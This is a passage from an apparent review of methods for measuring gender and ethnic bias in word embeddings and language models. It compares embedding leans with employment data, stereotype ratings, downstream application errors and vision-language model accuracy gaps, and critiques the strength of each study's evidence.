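Differences between the embeddings can't explain most of this disagreement, because the first two rows use the same kind of vectors and so do the next two. The studies also differ in their occupations, gender terms and formulas, and the published figures don't show which of these matters most. For example, Garg and colleagues' list of occupation words includes "retired" and "official", which probably adds noise. The 0.90 figure is the highest in a wide range, so it doesn't represent the results well.

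The gender lean of a word like "secretary" can reflect how the training text uses the word rather than who does the job. Sutton and colleagues list "secretary" among the occupations most associated with men in the embedding they study. In the Google News embedding, it is one of the occupations that lean furthest towards men relative to the actual gender mix of their workforce. Both embeddings were trained on news, where "secretary" often means a senior politician.

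Garg and colleagues also compared leans with employment in nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The relationship was significant in every decade, but leans explained only 11% to 30% of the variation. They suggest that a given lean means much the same in any decade, so a score of −0.05 corresponds to a workforce of about 12% women.

Their regression slopes are less stable than this suggests, falling from 47 in the 1910s to 22 in the 1990s. If each line passes through zero, as they report is roughly true, a score of −0.05 corresponds to about 9% women in the first decade and 25% in the last. Some of that change may be chance, because the slopes are uncertain, but it would still be unwise to convert a single word's score into a percentage.

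Leans in the Google News embedding predicted the share of Hispanic workers in an occupation (p < 10⁻⁵) and of Asian workers (p < 0.05), though these p-values do not measure how close the match is. The average lean of occupations towards Asian surnames also rose over the twentieth century, along with Asian Americans' share of those jobs. Any two rising trends will correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The analysis leaves out Black Americans because the researchers' method produced almost the same surnames for Black and White Americans.

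Comparisons between countries are harder still. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applies WEAT-style scores to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, and reports stronger gender stereotypes in more economically developed and individualistic countries. If this is right, a strong gender association in the text doesn't indicate a poor or traditional society. But researchers have to rule out two other explanations for such differences. Richer countries' languages tend to have more text online, which gives better-trained vectors and clearer associations, and translated terms can have different connotations.

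### Counting neighbours instead of comparing vectors

Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) argue in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* that vector similarity is a poor way to measure bias in a text. "Nurse" can move towards "she" just because both occur near "midwife". To find the words responsible, they expanded each vector so that every number corresponded to one neighbouring word. "Midwife", "matron" and "Filipina" were among the words that pulled "nurse" furthest towards female, while "enlisted", "surgeon" and "electrician" pulled it towards male.

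Their alternative score measures only how strongly an occupation co-occurs with the gender terms themselves. They tested it on Wikipedia by comparing the scores with two lists of US employment figures. The table gives the correlations. The word2vec and GloVe versions estimate co-occurrence from the trained vectors, which smooths the raw counts.

| Source of the score | Method | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
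|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Vector similarity | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| word2vec | Direct co-occurrence | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| GloVe | Vector similarity | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GloVe | Direct co-occurrence | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Positive PMI from counts | Vector similarity | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Positive PMI from counts | Direct co-occurrence | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Direct co-occurrence does better except with GloVe on the shorter list, though Rekabsaz and colleagues describe it as consistently better. The gain is clear for simple counts but small for word2vec, given how short the lists are.

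They also assume that gender bias in the text matches gender imbalance in the workforce, so that a higher correlation means a more accurate measurement of the text. If writers exaggerate how female nursing is, an accurate measurement of what they wrote could correlate less well with employment.

A second experiment avoids that assumption. The researchers added a copy of every Wikipedia sentence with its gendered words swapped, then retrained the vectors. They plotted five occupations that had leaned female and five that had leaned male. All ten leans shrank under both methods and ended within the range the researchers treat as unbiased. Because changing the text reduced the leans, this is good evidence that a lean reflects the training text.

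### Leans and what people believe

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found moderate agreement between projections and crowd workers' ratings of occupations. Garg and colleagues reused those ratings to test whether leans follow stereotypes or employment more closely. For 44 occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in leans and employment explained 41%. In a regression with both, only the ratings remained significant. Occupations that leaned more female than their workforce would suggest also tended to be rated more female than it would suggest (correlation 0.65).

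The Google News embedding seems closer to what people believe about jobs than to who does them. But those beliefs and actual employment are closely related, and 44 occupations are too few to separate them cleanly, so the regression doesn't prove that employment contributes nothing.

The match is much weaker for personality. Garg and colleagues compared leans with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine 230 adjectives are. The relationship was highly statistically significant, but in one comparison leans explained only 8.6% of the variation.

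A review, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, describes a test by Kurdi and colleagues of 20 social categories, such as professionals, Muslims and the unemployed. A standard theory in psychology predicts that stereotypes of warmth and competence are unrelated or opposed. In both the word vectors and people's IAT results, however, groups that scored as warmer also scored as more competent. This agreement counts in favour of embeddings because the pattern was unexpected.

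Agreement between a bias score and a known prejudice is weaker evidence when the test only checks which group is favoured. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used names from a field experiment in which researchers sent employers nearly 5,000 CVs, identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. European American names were also closer to pleasant words in GloVe, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Both results favour the same group, but the comparison doesn't test whether, within each group, the names closest to unpleasant words got the fewest interviews. Word frequency could also contribute to the GloVe result, as van Loon and colleagues found for Black and White names on Twitter.

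### Is an accurate lean a bias?

If "nurse" leans female in an embedding exactly as much as the nursing workforce does, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call that lean "veridical", or true to the facts. They define bias as any prior information, which every intelligent system needs, and prejudice as bias with harmful consequences. No algorithm can distinguish the two from the vectors alone, because the difference depends on the consequences of using them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore recommend compensating for prejudice in the system that uses the embedding, since removing it from the embedding would also remove meaning.

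The opposing view is that accuracy does not justify a bias when discrimination produced the facts being predicted. *Bias in Bios* (2019) trained classifiers to recognise people's occupations and compared how often they were right for men and for women in each occupation. The gaps correlated with existing gender imbalances, and the paper argues that such classifiers "compound injustices" where discrimination caused the imbalance.

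A classifier that has accurately learned that most surgeons are men can make the imbalance worse, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 surgeons, 150 are women. A recruiter's classifier recognises 80% of the men but only 60% of the women, so it finds 680 men and 90 women. Women make up 15% of the surgeons but under 12% of the candidates it finds.

Both sides agree that how an embedding is used is what matters, and they differ mainly over whether to call the lean itself a bias. In a statement from the University of Bath (2017), Narayanan, who helped develop WEAT, worried about systems "perpetuating historical patterns of bias" that society may be trying to leave behind.

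Removing the lean would destroy the evidence a historian of the 1950s is studying. A recruiter has no use for the share of women among surgeons once a CV shows that the applicant is a surgeon. The defence that a lean merely mirrors the workforce needs checking each time, because workforce shares account for anywhere from 9% to 81% of the variation in leans, and leans seem to follow stereotypes more closely than employment.

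### WEAT scores and errors in applications

Whether leans predict a system's behaviour is a separate empirical question, and for several years researchers mostly assumed that they do. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on hundreds of trained models across two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, which means working out who a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." The second was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

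Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. Train a word2vec or fastText embedding and calculate its WEAT effect size.
2. Train a system for the task on top of the embedding, without letting training alter the vectors.
3. Measure the system's bias as the gap between groups in precision (how many of its positive answers are right) or recall (how many of the true cases it finds).
4. Make the embedding less or more stereotyped, then repeat the measurements. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences. The other moved the finished vectors of pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together.
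5. Correlate the WEAT scores with the gaps.

If WEAT were a reliable guide, every combination would show a clear positive correlation. The results were mixed:

| Task | Group | Relationship with WEAT |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference | Gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech | Gender | None overall; for recall, positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the text |
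| Spanish hate speech | Gender | Never positive; negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech | Migrants | Positive only for recall with fastText and changed text; negative for precision with word2vec |

The unaltered models were also hard to predict. On the same English hate speech tweets, fastText systems had precision 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, while word2vec systems had precision 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that WEAT is still useful for describing human texts but should not be used to measure progress in debiasing. They recommend testing applications directly.

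### How far the negative result reaches

**The terms may not suit the task.** The English tests used WEAT's lists for career and family, maths and arts, and science and arts. Coreference was the only task where the system also had to link gender with occupations, and it gave the clearest correlation. There is little reason to expect the distance between "woman" and "algebra" to predict whether a classifier recognises abuse. This mismatch weakens the general conclusion but supports the practical advice, because a researcher can't know whether a list suits a task without testing on that task.

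An earlier Spanish translation of WEAT kept names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and has upper-class connotations. Its words for both science and art were also nearly all grammatically feminine. The researchers rebuilt the lists to balance grammatical gender, so that imbalance doesn't explain the absence of a correlation. They had only one Spanish test for each kind of bias and fewer data points than in English, so the Spanish results are less certain.

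A WEAT effect size is a poor measure of how strongly words lean, because it can be near its maximum when every lean is tiny. A study that correlates effect sizes with error gaps therefore tests the most common version of WEAT, not every way of measuring lean. The plain difference between average leans might predict error gaps better, but those who want to use it need to show that it does.

Fine-tuning a whole model changes its embeddings, so a bias score measured beforehand no longer describes the vectors in use. This is a good reason to expect a weak link between score and behaviour in many modern systems, but it can't explain the results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who kept the embeddings fixed. Even then, the layers on top can learn to ignore or amplify a bias in the embeddings.

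Changing the vectors can change a model's output. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The driver owns a cabinet" implies nothing about the driver's gender, but a model using GloVe gave a probability of 0.497 that "The man owns a cabinet" follows and only 0.040 that "The woman owns a cabinet" does.

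They generated about 2 million such pairs, all of which should be labelled neutral. The GloVe model labelled 39% of them neutral. After the researchers removed the he–she direction from every word and retrained the system, this rose to 52%, compared with 41% after removing a random direction. The result suggests that this kind of debiasing can change both WEAT and how applications behave. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had avoided it because they expected it to change only WEAT.

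One weakness of the score is that a model can wrongly reject "the driver is a man" and "the driver is a woman" equally often, so that its answers are not neutral but don't favour either gender. The gap between the "man" and "woman" versions of each sentence would be a better measure. Dev and colleagues found that removing a direction from the full contextual vectors of ELMo and BERT did not help. Removal worked for gender only when they applied it to the models' input vectors, before any context was added.

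**Search systems use cosine directly.** In search, no later layers stand between the vectors and the result. If *q* is a job advertisement and *f* and *m* are a woman's and a man's CV that are otherwise identical, all scaled to length 1, the gap in their ranking scores is:

$$q \cdot f - q \cdot m = q \cdot (f - m)$$

This gap has the same form as a lean, but it is between two CVs instead of two sets of terms. Uriot found one in his small search task.

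But a lean calculated with "she" and "he" predicts this gap only if *f* − *m* points in roughly the same direction as the difference between the embeddings of those two words. Even the differences between standard gender pairs point in quite different directions, so the difference between two CVs may not closely match the one between "she" and "he". Anyone with the search system can calculate the gap on real CVs and doesn't need the word test.

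### Text Sensitivity Bias and accuracy gaps

Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025) introduced Text Sensitivity Bias, the score based on subtracting a sensitive term, in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*. They also measured model behaviour, so the two can be compared. They showed LLaVA models photographs of people and asked questions such as "Is the main figure in this picture a nurse?" The accuracy gap for an occupation is the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women.

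The words' gender leanings seem to match the models' answers. "Boatman", "electrician" and "referee" lean male, and "nurse", "dancer" and "cheerleader" lean female. These occupations appear 20 times in the four models' tables of gender gaps, and each time the gap is in the same direction as the word's leaning. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, for instance, the gap is 0.204 for boatmen and −0.100 for nurses.

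This agreement is much less impressive given how the occupations and words were selected. For each model, the tables include only the 12 of 51 occupations with the largest gaps, and Ji and colleagues chose the six words to illustrate consistent leans. Agreement should be easiest to find among extreme cases like these. Men also have the higher accuracy in 35 of the 48 entries, so always guessing "male" would be right 73% of the time.

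Ji and colleagues do not report a correlation between TSB and the accuracy gaps. They instead emphasise that the gaps match a separate "fairness score", which estimates how much the image regions behind an answer reveal about the person's gender, age or skin tone. They describe the correlations as strong but give no coefficient, and they acknowledge that the two measures agree in sign but not in size.

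For age and skin tone, the tables give the size of each accuracy gap but not which group did worse, so they allow only a rough check of size. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the correlation between an occupation's accuracy gap and the difference between its highest and lowest TSB scores, calculated from the published tables, is 0.28 for age and −0.07 for skin tone. With 12 hand-picked occupations each, neither value is distinguishable from zero. Scores for all 51 occupations would allow a far better test.

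### Gendered concepts that leak into answers

*Guilt by Association*, from October 2026, comes closer to linking representation and output. It studies semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in a prompt influences what a language model writes. When a prompt said that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food, models gave answers closer in meaning to koalas than when the sentence about Henry was left out. All nine models tested showed this leakage, and four showed more of it when the prompt was about two different people than when it was about one person.

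The researchers then collected 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. For a store, the direct prompt described someone shopping there, and the indirect prompt described someone walking past. The models had to give the person's likely gender. Across the female-associated concepts, the indirect prompts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, the indirect prompts had, on average, 73% of the effect of the direct ones.

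For four models, the paper also measured the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. The indirect prompts shifted the log-odds towards the stereotyped gender by 0.66 on average, nearly doubling the odds.

The researchers checked each concept's label against its lean in GloVe, and the sign of the lean matched the label for all 124 concepts. The sign of the shift in the language models' probabilities matched the label for 119 concepts with the indirect prompts and 111 with the direct ones. The lean in GloVe, an older static embedding, therefore predicted the direction of the newer models' behaviour for about 90% of the concepts or more.

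This is weaker evidence of the lean's predictive value than it seems. The concepts were chosen because they are stereotyped, many of them from WEAT's own lists, and a person asked to label them would have done just as well. The paper does not correlate the size of the leans with the size of the shifts. The leans averaged 0.073 for female concepts and −0.038 for male ones, and some were as small as 0.003, so a different set of gender terms could easily reverse their sign. GloVe is also not the model that wrote the answers, and both may have learned the same stereotypes from similar text.

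Output scores can have a common offset too. In the indirect prompts, the 21 neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop, shifted the log-odds slightly towards "she" in all four models, by 0.23 in Mistral 7B. In that model, female concepts shifted the log-odds by 1.02 towards "she" and male concepts by only 0.55 towards "he". Correcting for the neutral shift makes these 0.79 and 0.78, so the apparent difference in strength almost disappears.

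Apsel and Jones found that switching on reasoning can change a model's answers without retraining, so a fixed lean could not predict every answer even if it came from the right model. To test the link properly, researchers would need to measure leans inside the model that produces the answers, use concepts not chosen for their stereotypes, and check whether larger leans go with larger shifts in each way of running the model, such as with and without reasoning.
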